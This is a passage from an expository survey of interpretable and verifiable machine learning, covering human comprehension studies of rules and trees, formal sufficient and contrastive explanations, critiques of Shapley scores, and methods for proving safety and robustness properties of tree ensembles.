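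The last condition of rule 6 requires 0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency admission, and the expert translated it as "admitted in emergency". That is correct if the variables are coded as −1 and +1. If they are coded as 0 and 1, the condition fails only for Hispanic patients who were not emergency admissions. Under that coding the rule contains a second racial condition, which someone looking for bias in the English version would miss.

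Experts' approval of a rule set is therefore weak evidence that they have understood what it does. Emergency physicians also found EVOTER's blood-pressure rules meaningful, although three of the 17 could never apply. Judging whether a rule looks medically sensible is different from working out which patients it covers. A computer could work out which patients the diabetes rules cover by trying all 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations of their 21 features. Someone would first have to turn the English version into precise conditions, which might reveal some of the mistakes.

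### Tables, trees and lists

A model's format affects how well people read it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had users solve problems with four formats: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions test a weighted combination of features. Users answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats, and they voted the tables the easiest to use.

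A decision table has a row or column for each combination of conditions that matters. The loan list from earlier looks like this as a table:

| Age | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 25 | below 40 | any | refuse |
| below 25 | 40 or more | any | grant |
| 25 or more | below 20 | above 5 | refuse |
| 25 or more | below 20 | 5 or less | grant |
| 25 or more | 20 or more | any | grant |

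In a table, each applicant matches exactly one row, so the reader doesn't need to remember that R2 applies only when R1 does not. This may partly explain why tables did well. But the advantage probably doesn't extend to large models, because each extra yes-or-no condition can double the number of rows. A table for 20 independent conditions could need over a million rows.

The type of complexity matters as well as the amount. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested rule sets in two invented settings, one about recipes and one about medicine. Participants had to predict the model's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would alter the answer. New intermediate concepts slowed people down more than extra length or repeated features did. In the loan example, an intermediate concept might be "overstretched",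 defined as an income below 20 and a debt above 5. The rule "refuse if overstretched" is shorter than R1, but the reader has to remember the definition or look it up.

Kodavanti and colleagues justify counting conditions partly on the grounds that fewer conditions reduce the mental effort for an expert, but a count treats all conditions alike, even though some may take more effort than others. If the results of Lage and colleagues apply to evolved rules, a count may overstate the effort of reading the repeated conditions in EVOTER's Flappy Bird rules. It may also understate the effort of reading a condition that compares 0.18 times one yes-or-no feature with 0.38 times another, although Lage and colleagues did not test conditions of that kind.

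Many comprehension experiments measure speed more than mistakes. For example, *An Exploration and Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), a study of how the layout of rules affects readers, deliberately used tasks that focus on efficiency rather than correctness. These experiments help designers, but someone who approves a medical rule set can usually take an extra minute, so whether they reach a wrong conclusion matters more than how quickly they read.

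*RuleMatrix* (2018) presented a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, as an interactive matrix. Nine participants aged 22 to 30 completed 12 tasks in an average total of 14 minutes and 43 seconds, and were right most of the time. They needed extra time for the task that required searching through several rules and comparing several features. This is consistent with the idea that the difficulty comes mainly from how rules relate to each other. However, the study can't show whether the matrix helped, because it had only nine participants and didn't test another format.

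### Applying, recalling and reversing a decision

Experiments have not settled whether rules are easier to use than other simple models. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reviews studies that compared rules with weights, which are numbers that show how strongly each feature counts for or against a decision. Rules did better in some studies and weights in others, depending on the task and the data.

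Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. They trained one neural network to predict wine quality and another to predict whether mushrooms were edible, using six features for each. Participants saw an explanation of the network as a decision tree, as a set of weights, or as a mixture of both. In the forward task, they predicted the network's output for a given case. In the counterfactual task, they had to change one feature so that the network would give the other output.

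Weights helped most with wine, where the features had a roughly linear relationship with quality, while the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the relationship was less regular. The mushroom tree was also more complex than the wine tree, so a tree's size alone does not predict whether it will be the most useful explanation.

People were significantly less accurate in the forward task when they had to recall the tree than when they could see it. Recalling the weights did not cause the same problem. This may be because someone who remembers that alcohol counts strongly in favour of a wine can still make a reasonable guess, whereas following a tree from memory requires recalling the right features, order and thresholds. Doctors or loan officers who read a rule set once and then work from memory may therefore make more mistakes than a test with the rules on screen would suggest.

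Counterfactual tasks were harder than forward tasks. In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, and found that people using a tree often tried to cross a threshold, either at the top of the tree or near the leaf. The loan list shows how starting at the top can fail. Suppose a 22-year-old has an income of 15 and a debt of 8. The top test of the five-leaf tree is "age below 25?", but an applicant of 25 with the same finances meets R1 and still doesn't get the loan. Paying off the debt doesn't help the 22-year-old either, because R2 still applies, but raising the income to 40 does. To find this out, the reader has to follow a different path through the tree for each possible change.

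Some participants instead relied on whatever example or feature came easily to mind, which was the least effective strategy for counterfactual tasks. These tasks matter because people affected by a decision often want to know what they could change, and working that out is harder than checking why the decision went against them.

Participants had to predict the networks' outputs, but the trees and weights only approximated the networks, so someone could read a tree perfectly and still get the wrong answer. The experiment therefore measures how useful an explanation is, which includes its accuracy as well as its clarity. An evolved rule set that makes the decisions itself would not have this source of error.

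Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people use these explanations, including limits on memory and a trade-off between accuracy and time. It reproduced most of the findings and matched participants' answers better than standard machine learning models did. Developers could use a model like this to screen explanations before testing them on people. So far, the researchers have fitted it only to wine and mushroom problems with six features, which are much simpler than a list of dozens of evolved rules.

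### Right answers without understanding

Many studies measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, which they can sometimes do without knowing what the rules mean. *ReShap* (2026) distils game-playing neural networks into simpler models, including decision trees. In its human study, 50 participants saw a decision tree alongside situations from Ms. Pac-Man and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The study recorded their accuracy and response times over four trials. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

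The features in this tree have names such as F7, F11 and F13. A neural network computed them from the screen, and they have no clear meaning in the game. In one example, F13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader moves right. F7 is 0, below 1.97, and F11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader moves left twice and reaches action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can do this without knowing whether F13 describes a ghost, a pellet or something else, but they could not tell whether action 7 is a good idea. *ReShap* lists assigning meanings to the features as future work. It also leaves comparisons between kinds of model to later studies, so even perfect scores would not show that trees are easier to understand than the alternatives.

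*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) more directly measured the gap between predicting and understanding. Participants used explanations to predict an AI system's decisions about time series, then described the rule they thought the system followed. They had to infer this rule rather than read it. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions correctly. Only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern.

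People who described the rule correctly did not always predict its decisions well either. In a group whose explanations were 85 per cent correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions. The mismatch may partly reflect the difficulty of putting an abstract rule about unfamiliar data into a few sentences, as the study acknowledges. Still, nine people who predicted well described the rule wrongly, so relying on one measure is risky. Someone with a wrong idea of the rule may predict ordinary cases well but fail on the unusual ones where a safety check matters most.

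### Noticing when a model is wrong

Readable models should also help people catch bad decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight features, and its predictions were the same in every version.

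People who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause was information overload, with the numbers on the screen distracting people from the apartment's unusual features.

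The models in these experiments were linear formulas, so the result may not carry over to rules. A rule such as R2 has few numbers to distract anyone, and an absurd condition might stand out more than a badly chosen weight. An EVOTER rule with seven conditions and ten coefficients, like rule 6 for diabetes, looks more like the displays that caused the problem. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that people will catch errors just because they can see how a model works. A reviewer may do better by deciding what should happen in a few unusual cases before looking at the rules.

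### Explanations written by language models

Evolved formulas can be too long for anyone to follow, but a language model can turn them into ordinary prose within seconds. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) does this for factory scheduling. Jobs arrive unpredictably, each has several operations in a fixed order, and a formula decides which machine handles each operation and when. Genetic programming evolves the formula by combining features, such as the amount of work waiting at a machine, using functions such as subtraction, minimum and maximum.

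Xu and colleagues point out that practitioners often can't follow such formulas, and that strict limits on size can harm the search. EvoSpeak therefore uses a language model before evolution to analyze successful formulas and generate new ones for the starting population, and again after evolution to write a report explaining the final formula. Because the language model does not take part in every generation, the search can use large populations without thousands of extra queries.

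The claims about EvoSpeak cover both better schedules and better understanding. Xu and colleagues evaluate schedules with five measures: the longest delay past a due date, the average delay, the average time a job spends in the system, and versions of the two averages that give important jobs more weight. These measures can show how well a formula schedules jobs, but not whether the report describes the formula correctly or whether a factory planner who reads it could predict the next decision. A misleading report could easily accompany a good schedule, because the formula sets the schedule regardless of what the report contains.

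*ReShap* also uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain its trees and formulas in prose. The participants in its comprehension task worked from the tree itself, so the task did not test the prose explanations.

Faithfulness needs its own test because mistakes are harder to notice in an explanation that is fluent and mostly right. Suppose a scheduler gives each machine the score max(work in queue, 50) and sends the next job to the machine with the lowest score. A language model might produce the explanation that jobs go to the machine with the least work waiting. That is correct for queues of 60 and 90, but queues of 20 and 40 both score 50, so some other detail of the program decides between them.

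One possible test of an explanation is to give it to a person or program that has not seen the formula, ask for a formula that behaves as described, and compare the two formulas in many situations. Frequent disagreement would show that the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. Agreement on a sample would support the explanation but not prove it. For trees and simple rules, a computer can check a precise explanation against every possible input.

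## What counts as a correct explanation of one decision?

A computer can check an explanation only if "correct" is defined exactly. Researchers use two definitions. A sufficient reason lists the facts that guarantee a decision, and a contrastive explanation lists the facts that would have to change to reverse it. Both depend on what the model does for every possible input, so "correct" means true of the model. The decision may still be wrong, and a reader may misunderstand the explanation.

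### Sufficient reasons and changes

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that forces the decision whatever the other features are, and that contains no value it could do without. If f is the model and v is the applicant, a set S of features forces the decision when this holds:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

An applicant aged 22 has an income of 10 and a debt of 8. R1 fires, so the loan list refuses the loan. Income and debt together are a sufficient reason, because anyone with these two values meets R1 at any age. Income and age are another, because a 22-year-old with an income of 10 meets R2 whatever the debt. Income alone is not enough, since a 40-year-old with the same income and no debt gets the loan. Debt and age are not enough either, since an applicant with the same debt and age but an income of 50 gets the loan.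 The refusal therefore has two sufficient reasons although only R1 fired, and a clerk who quotes R1 is correct but leaves out the second.

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed, again with no unnecessary features. For this applicant, income alone is a contrastive explanation, because raising it to 40 would get the loan approved. Debt and age together are another, because the list would grant the loan to a 25-year-old with a debt of 5.

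Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could reverse the decision while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, so the reason would not be sufficient. Programs use this link to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

A contrastive explanation that names income means only that some other income would reverse the decision. An income of 30 would not, because R2 would still apply. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) define a stronger kind, which guarantees the new outcome by specifying both the new values and the old values that must stay the same. For example, a 22-year-old with an income of 30 and no debt would get the loan at 25. Age and debt could be the sufficient reason for that new decision. The lender can then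 promise the loan at 25 if the applicant still has no debt, even if their income falls. Without the debt condition, the promise could fail because R1 might apply.

Ignatiev and colleagues computed such explanations for boosted trees and neural networks. These explanations generally required changing no more features than those from popular tools that offer a single alternative input, and their guarantee can cover many inputs at once.

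### Irrelevant tests in a decision tree

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability. The usual explanation of a tree's decision is the list of tests on the path to the leaf, but that list can include tests the decision didn't need. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows this with a two-test tree, taken from a textbook, that sorts points into crosses and circles. The tree first tests whether y is above 0.73. If it is, the point is classified as a cross. If not, the tree tests whether x is above 0.64, and classifies the point as a cross if it is and a circle if it isn't. A point with y = 0.5 and x = 0.8 goes through both tests and is classified as a cross. But its x value is enough to determine that result, because a y above 0.73 would also have led to a cross.

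The five-leaf loan tree has the same fault on three of its five paths.

| Path | Decision | Irrelevant test |
|---|---|---|
| age below 25, income below 40 | refuse | none |
| age below 25, income 40 or more | grant | age |
| age 25 or more, income below 20, debt above 5 | refuse | age |
| age 25 or more, income below 20, debt 5 or less | grant | income |
| age 25 or more, income 20 or more | grant | none |

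On the fourth path, the lender would tell a successful applicant that a low income was part of the reason for the loan.

A path also depends on how the tree is arranged. The five-leaf tree refuses the 22-year-old with an income of 10 and a debt of 8 after testing age and income. The six-leaf tree, which tests income first, refuses the same person after testing income and debt. The two trees give every applicant the same decision, which *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls predictive equivalence. Each decision therefore has the same sufficient reasons in both trees, even though their paths differ.

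Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) measured how common irrelevant tests are in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. They trained trees on 67 public data sets with IAI, a commercial tool designed for interpretable trees, and with the older program ITI. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9 per cent in the ITI trees contained at least one irrelevant feature. (The detailed table for ITI repeats the one for IAI, so readers can't check the ITI average against it.) They also list 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, where the share of paths with an irrelevant feature ranged from 11 to 80 per cent per tree.

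Even the smallest possible tree can have paths with redundant tests. In published trees from exact learners that optimise the balance of accuracy and size, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths had redundant tests. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five tests where two would be enough.

The difference can be much larger in deep trees. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, while its sufficient reasons contain five or six features. Part of the difference arises because ITI trees often test the same feature several times along a path.

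A path in a decision tree can contain any number of redundant tests. Suppose a model answers yes if at least one of m features is present. Whatever order a tree tests the features in, it must continue until it finds one that is present or has tested them all, so its longest path has m tests. If only the last feature tested is present, that feature alone is a sufficient reason for the answer, and the path is m times as long as it needs to be.

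### How hard is it to find a sufficient reason?

Removing redundant features from an explanation is easy for a single tree. A program starts with all the applicant's values fixed and frees one feature at a time. After each step, it checks whether the applicant could now reach a leaf with a different decision. If so, it fixes that feature again. On a laptop, removing the redundancy from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for IAI trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI trees.

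The result contains no unnecessary feature, but another sufficient reason might have fewer features. Finding the smallest one is much harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared several such questions for models with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and the brackets give the formal complexity class.

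| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these values force the decision? | fast | fast | hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard (NP-complete) | fast | hard (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many inputs with these values get a yes? | fast | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

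Trees are easier to explain than neural networks on every question, but neither trees nor linear models are easier on all of them. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability. These results are for the worst case, and many real models are easier to explain.

Rule lists are harder to explain than trees, even though they look simpler. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that no fast method can find a sufficient reason for every rule list unless all NP problems have fast solutions, which few researchers expect. Even working out whether a list ever grants a loan can be hard. Any logic puzzle made of yes-or-no constraints can be turned into a rule list where each constraint has a rule that refuses anyone who breaks it, and the default grants the loan. Somebody gets the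 loan only if the puzzle has a solution. In a tree, a program only has to look for a leaf labeled "grant". Converting the list to a tree doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the tree may be enormous.

Rule sets are hard for similar reasons. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) proved in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* that even checking a proposed sufficient reason is hard for random forests. The checker has to show that the values in the reason force the decision for every input that contains them, and that removing any one of them would allow a different decision.

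Practical tools use a SAT solver, the counterpart of an SMT solver for yes-or-no variables, to check whether the fixed values force the decision. The solver receives a formula that combines the model, the fixed values and the condition that the decision is different. If the formula has no solution, the fixed values force the decision. With the 22-year-old's income and debt fixed and age free, the solver finds no way to get the loan, so age can stay free. Freeing debt as well gives a solution, such as a 40-year-old without debt, so debt has to stay fixed. Freeing income instead also gives a solution, so income and debt are the sufficient reason. The method needs about one check per feature, though each check can be slow.

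If the program frees debt before it frees age, it finds income and age instead. A lender could therefore choose an order that keeps a sensitive attribute out of the explanation. Listing all the sufficient reasons prevents this.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that this is often feasible. They trained 360 rule lists of 6 to 2,055 rules each. For each list, their tool took at most 30 minutes to find every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for every case in the data. Most cases had only one sufficient reason, but the average for a data set was as high as 22.7. Sufficient reasons had an average length of 1 to 15.8 features. Contrastive explanations, which are more useful to someone who wants to reverse a decision, averaged at most 2.8.

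Explanations of random forests can be quick to compute but long to read. Izza and Marques-Silva could usually explain forests of realistic size in a fraction of a second. But in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), sufficient reasons for a forest trained on the COMPAS reoffending data averaged 33 conditions and took 1.45 seconds. Anchors, which tests random variations of a case to find conditions that nearly always give the same decision, needed about three. Its explanations were right 98 per cent of the time and applied to more cases. Many readers would prefer three conditions with a few exceptions to 33 with none, but the exceptions matter if the explanation is meant as a promise to an applicant.

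*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) found that the explanations approximate methods gave for boosted trees could omit necessary values or include redundant ones.

Some of the conditions may only rule out impossible people, such as the newborn aged over 80 in the diabetes example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solver-based methods can include facts about the domain. Excluding impossible inputs can make a sufficient reason shorter, because it has fewer cases to cover.

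Formal explanations for evolved rule sets remain a research gap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) states that no earlier work was known on formal explanations for rule sets. This overlooks Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's hardness proof for rule sets, although their experiments covered only lists. The proof also assumes that the rule set gives one definite decision for each input. A solver for an evolved set would have to represent the weighted vote as well as the rules.

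### Can feature-importance scores replace sufficient reasons?

Many tools instead give each feature a score. The best known, SHAP, is based on Shapley values from game theory. If an applicant's features are revealed one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed.

Suppose another lender grants loans to everyone who has a job, except people who have missed payments on all three of rent, credit card and phone. Count a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and assume the four features are independent and each equally likely to be yes or no. An applicant who has a job but has missed all three kinds of payment doesn't get the loan. The job is irrelevant, because the lender would refuse this applicant with or without it.

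The chance of a loan is 7/16 before anything is known. Revealing the job first raises that chance by 7/16. Revealing the job after one missed payment raises it by 3/8, after two by 1/4, and after all three by nothing. The job's score is the average of these four increases, 0.27. The four features' scores must add up to the total change from 7/16 to 0, so each missed payment gets −0.23. The job therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, although it is irrelevant to this decision.

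*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with the same fault, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no features. These results show that the fault is possible but don't establish how common it is. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports further cases from experiments with both exact Shapley values and SHAP's estimates. On one benchmark, though, the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

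One defence of the scores is that their sign matters. The job's score is positive because having a job generally helps, and this applicant failed in spite of it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this argument because the irrelevant feature plays no part in producing or changing the decision. The defence is reasonable if the scores are meant to describe how information about a job shifts the model's expected output. Zhou and colleagues also accept that an explanation can be useful without capturing a model's full behaviour. But the applicant wants to know what caused the refusal, and the largest score points to the wrong feature.

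Sufficient reasons are limited too, because they normally guarantee only the decision, not the model's confidence in it. A boosted model might be 51 per cent confident in one case and 95 per cent confident in another that shares the same values. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the logical approach to boosted trees' confidence as well as their predicted class.

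## How is a safety property proved for a tree or a set of rules?

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision for everyone who shares certain values with one applicant. A safety proof gives the same kind of guarantee for a group that the lender chooses in advance, such as everyone with an income of 40 or more. For a single tree, a program can find the proof almost instantly by comparing intervals. When many trees or rules vote, the same check can take hours or end without an answer, so researchers have developed better search methods and models that are easier to check.

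### Checking one tree

The leaves of a tree divide all possible inputs into boxes that don't overlap. A safety property also describes a box, which contains the inputs for which the lender forbids a certain decision. The tree breaks the property only if a leaf that makes this decision has a box that overlaps the forbidden box. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap on every feature, so a leaf can't break the property if its interval and the forbidden box's interval are separate on at least one feature.

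Two of the loan tree's five leaves are refusals. The table compares these two leaves with two properties: "the tree never refuses an applicant with an income of 40 or more" and "the tree never refuses an applicant with a debt of 5 or less".

| Refusing leaf | Income 40 or more | Debt 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| age below 25, income below 40 | no overlap on income | overlap |
| age 25 or more, income below 20, debt above 5 | no overlap on income | no overlap on debt |

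This proves the first property and refutes the second. Anyone in the overlap, such as a 24-year-old with an income of 30 and no debt, is a counterexample. The overlap is a box, so the lender also learns that the second property fails for everyone under 25 with an income below 40 and a debt of 5 or less.

Rule lists are harder to check, because earlier rules may decide some of the inputs in a rule's box. If no refusing rule's box overlaps the forbidden box, the property holds. But an overlap may be a false alarm, as with rule 6 of EVOTER's blood-pressure list, which only seems to cover a patient at 40 mmHg. To rule out false alarms, the verifier has to subtract the earlier rules' boxes, which makes long lists hard to check.

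The box argument also requires each condition to compare one feature with a constant. EVOTER's cart-pole rule has a curved boundary, so a proof about it needs a solver that can handle cubic terms.

### Small changes to the input

Many safety questions are about small errors, such as a mistyped income or a noisy sensor. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, define two properties for this. A model g is stable on an input x if every input within a distance k of x gets the same decision:

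g(z) = g(x) for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ k

The model is robust on x if that decision is also correct. The result depends on how distance is measured. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature, L1 is the sum of all the changes, and L0 is the number of features that change.

For a single tree, the verifier calculates how far the input x is from each leaf with a different decision. Suppose an applicant aged 26 with an income of 30 and no debt gets the loan, and two leaves lead to refusal. The nearer one requires an age of 24 or less, in whole years. The other requires the income to fall by more than 10 and the debt to rise above 5. The decision is therefore stable if each value can be wrong by 1, but not by 2. The time this check takes is proportional to the size of the tree.

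No useful classifier is robust everywhere. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* that inputs right beside a boundary between two decisions always fail the robustness test. Researchers therefore pick a set of test inputs and report the share on which the model is robust. Each success proves that all inputs close to one test input get the same decision, but it does not cover inputs far from the test set.

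### Combinations of paths

In a tree ensemble, every input reaches one leaf in each tree. The inputs that reach a particular combination of leaves form the intersection of those leaves' boxes, which is also a box. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) prove in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* that these boxes cover all inputs without overlapping, so checking every combination checks every input. But an ensemble of B trees of depth d can have up to 2^(d·B) combinations. For ten trees of depth 10, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

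Fortunately, many combinations are impossible. Suppose a lender adds up the scores of two trees, refuses the loan if the total is negative, and wants to prove that no applicant without debt is ever turned down. For applicants without debt, each tree comes down to one test:

- Tree A gives −1 if income is below 20, and otherwise +2.
- Tree B gives +2 if income is below 40, and otherwise −1.

The only negative total is −2, which would require an income both below 20 and at least 40. The three possible combinations total 1, 4 and 1, so the property holds.

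Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool, VoRF, goes through the trees one by one, narrows the box at each step, and abandons a combination once its box is empty. They tested it on random forests that use six input features to predict whether two vehicles will collide. Checking robustness around 3,000 test cases took about an hour and a half for 25 trees of depth 20. That forest was 94.5 per cent accurate but robust on only 29.6 per cent of the cases. A forest with trees of depth 10 was less accurate, at 90.0 per cent, but more robust, at 50.3 per cent.

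Images of handwritten digits were much harder because they have 784 features, one for each pixel. Different trees rarely test the same pixels, so few combinations are impossible. VoRF listed all the combinations for four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. VoRF checked robustness for 25 trees of depth 20 in about five hours, but only against tiny changes within a 5-by-5 patch of pixels at a time.

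A quicker method is to calculate limits on the output. The sum of the lowest leaf in each tree can't be higher than the true minimum, and finding it takes one look at each leaf. In the loan example this lower limit is −1 − 1 = −2, which is too low to prove anything. VoTE, a successor to VoRF that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) introduced in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, also handles gradient boosting. The version in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) combines limits with splitting:

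1. Calculate limits on the output for the whole region of interest.
2. If they settle the question, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a tree, split the region along that tree's boxes, and repeat for each part.

Splitting the loan example along tree A proves the property in one round. For incomes below 20, tree A gives −1 and tree B can only give +2, so the total is 1. For incomes of 20 or more, tree A gives +2 and tree B gives at least −1, so the total is at least 1. In large ensembles, splitting this way can check many combinations at once.

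VoRF also used output limits to prove what the literature calls global safety, which requires every output to stay within a set range. In this case, predicted probabilities had to lie between 0 and 1. The proofs took seconds at most, but averaging probabilities guarantees this property anyway, so the short times are little evidence of how quickly VoRF could prove harder ones. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that the term "global safety" may be misleading and that engineers usually demand much more of a safe system.

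VoRF also uses the same 32-bit arithmetic and order of calculation as the library that trained the forests. Different rounding could move a total that is very close to the threshold to the other side, and the proof would then no longer describe the software in use.

### Why some ensembles defeat every method

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total. Like the hardness argument for rule lists, their proof starts from a logic puzzle, which they turn into an ensemble. The puzzle has m constraints on true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true". Each constraint becomes a small tree that gives −m on the one path where the constraint fails and +1 on all the others. If every constraint holds, the total is m. If any constraint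 fails, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. Some input therefore gives a positive total exactly when the puzzle has a solution. According to Calzavara and colleagues, later work largely extended the result to trees with only one test each.

This is a worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by translating the problem into integer programming, which looks for the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For the two loan trees, the translation goes as follows:

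1. Create a variable for each test. Let p₂₀ be 1 if income is below 20 and 0 if not, and define p₄₀ in the same way.
2. Add the constraint p₂₀ ≤ p₄₀, because an income below 20 is also below 40.
3. Create a variable for each leaf, and require exactly one leaf per tree to be active, in agreement with the tests.
4. Add up the scores of the active leaves, and require the total to break the property.

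Here the total is −p₂₀ + 2(1 − p₂₀) + 2p₄₀ − (1 − p₄₀), which simplifies to 1 + 3(p₄₀ − p₂₀). Since p₂₀ can't exceed p₄₀, the total is never below 1. The solver finds no solution, which proves the property. To measure robustness, the solver also minimizes the distance between the new input and the original. An SMT solver can work from the same constraints written as a logical formula.

Kantchelian and colleagues applied this to 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s with an error rate of 0.25 per cent. For each of 100 images, the solver found the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Despite their accuracy, the boosted trees and a random forest were the easiest to fool of all the models tested, which included a neural network.

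They then trained a more robust model by adding altered images to the training data in every round, more than 11 million in total. An attacker had to change far more pixels to fool this model, but it was easier to fool when the changes were measured by the three other distances. After a day, the solver still hadn't found an optimal attack. Making a model more robust in one respect can thus make it harder to verify.

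### Searching with bounds

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced a search method that gives useful answers even if it runs out of time. The tool, Veritas, searches for the highest total that any allowed input can reach. It builds combinations one leaf at a time. For each unfinished combination, it adds the scores of the leaves chosen so far to the highest score that each remaining tree could still contribute, then continues with the most promising combination.

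These estimates are never too low, so the highest one is an upper bound on the true maximum. Veritas also runs a variant of the search that gives less weight to the remaining trees. This variant completes combinations sooner, and each completed combination corresponds to a real input, so its total is a lower bound on the maximum. If the property requires the total to stay below 10, an upper bound of 8 proves it and a lower bound of 12 refutes it. If the lower bound is 8 and the upper bound is 12 when time runs out, the property is neither proved nor refuted.

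Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random questions for each of four data sets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths of 3 to 8 and a 30-second time limit. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as MERGE, the leading earlier method. The lower bound was at least half the upper bound in more than 95 per cent of cases on three of the data sets, and in 69 per cent on the fourth, which came from particle physics. The gap between the bounds doesn't matter if the threshold in the property lies well outside it.

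The search can also reveal odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for. One model predicted a YouTube video's view count from words in its title and description. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude.

Veritas directly accepts only limits on individual features. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues worked around this by adding extra trees when verifying tree ensembles that control a system over time. Veritas was still much faster than general-purpose solvers.

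### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Another approach is to avoid ensembles that are hard to verify. Calzavara and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example in which three trees vote, each testing the same feature against a different threshold (10, 12 and 17). Suppose the feature is 11 and can change by up to 2. Lowering it can make the first tree wrong and raising it can make the second wrong, but no single change does both, so the majority stays right. A verifier that checks each tree separately would count two wrong trees and raise a false alarm.

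False alarms of this kind can't happen if thresholds for the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart, where k is the largest allowed change. Calzavara and colleagues call such an ensemble large-spread. An allowed change to one feature can then cross a threshold in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict. The verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree, combines just enough of the smallest ones to change the majority vote, and checks whether the combined change is within the allowed limit. The running time grows little faster than the size of the ensemble.

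Ordinary random forests don't meet this condition. In the experiments, any two trees had thresholds too close together, because trees tend to reuse the same important thresholds. The training method therefore grows extra trees, keeps those with the fewest clashes, and moves clashing thresholds apart by random amounts. Moving a threshold may leave accuracy on the training data unchanged, as with the income threshold of R2 in the loan list.

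The table shows results for 101 trees and the largest change tested on each data set. The ordinary forest comes first in each cell.

| Task | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.72, 0.94 |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.52, 0.89 |
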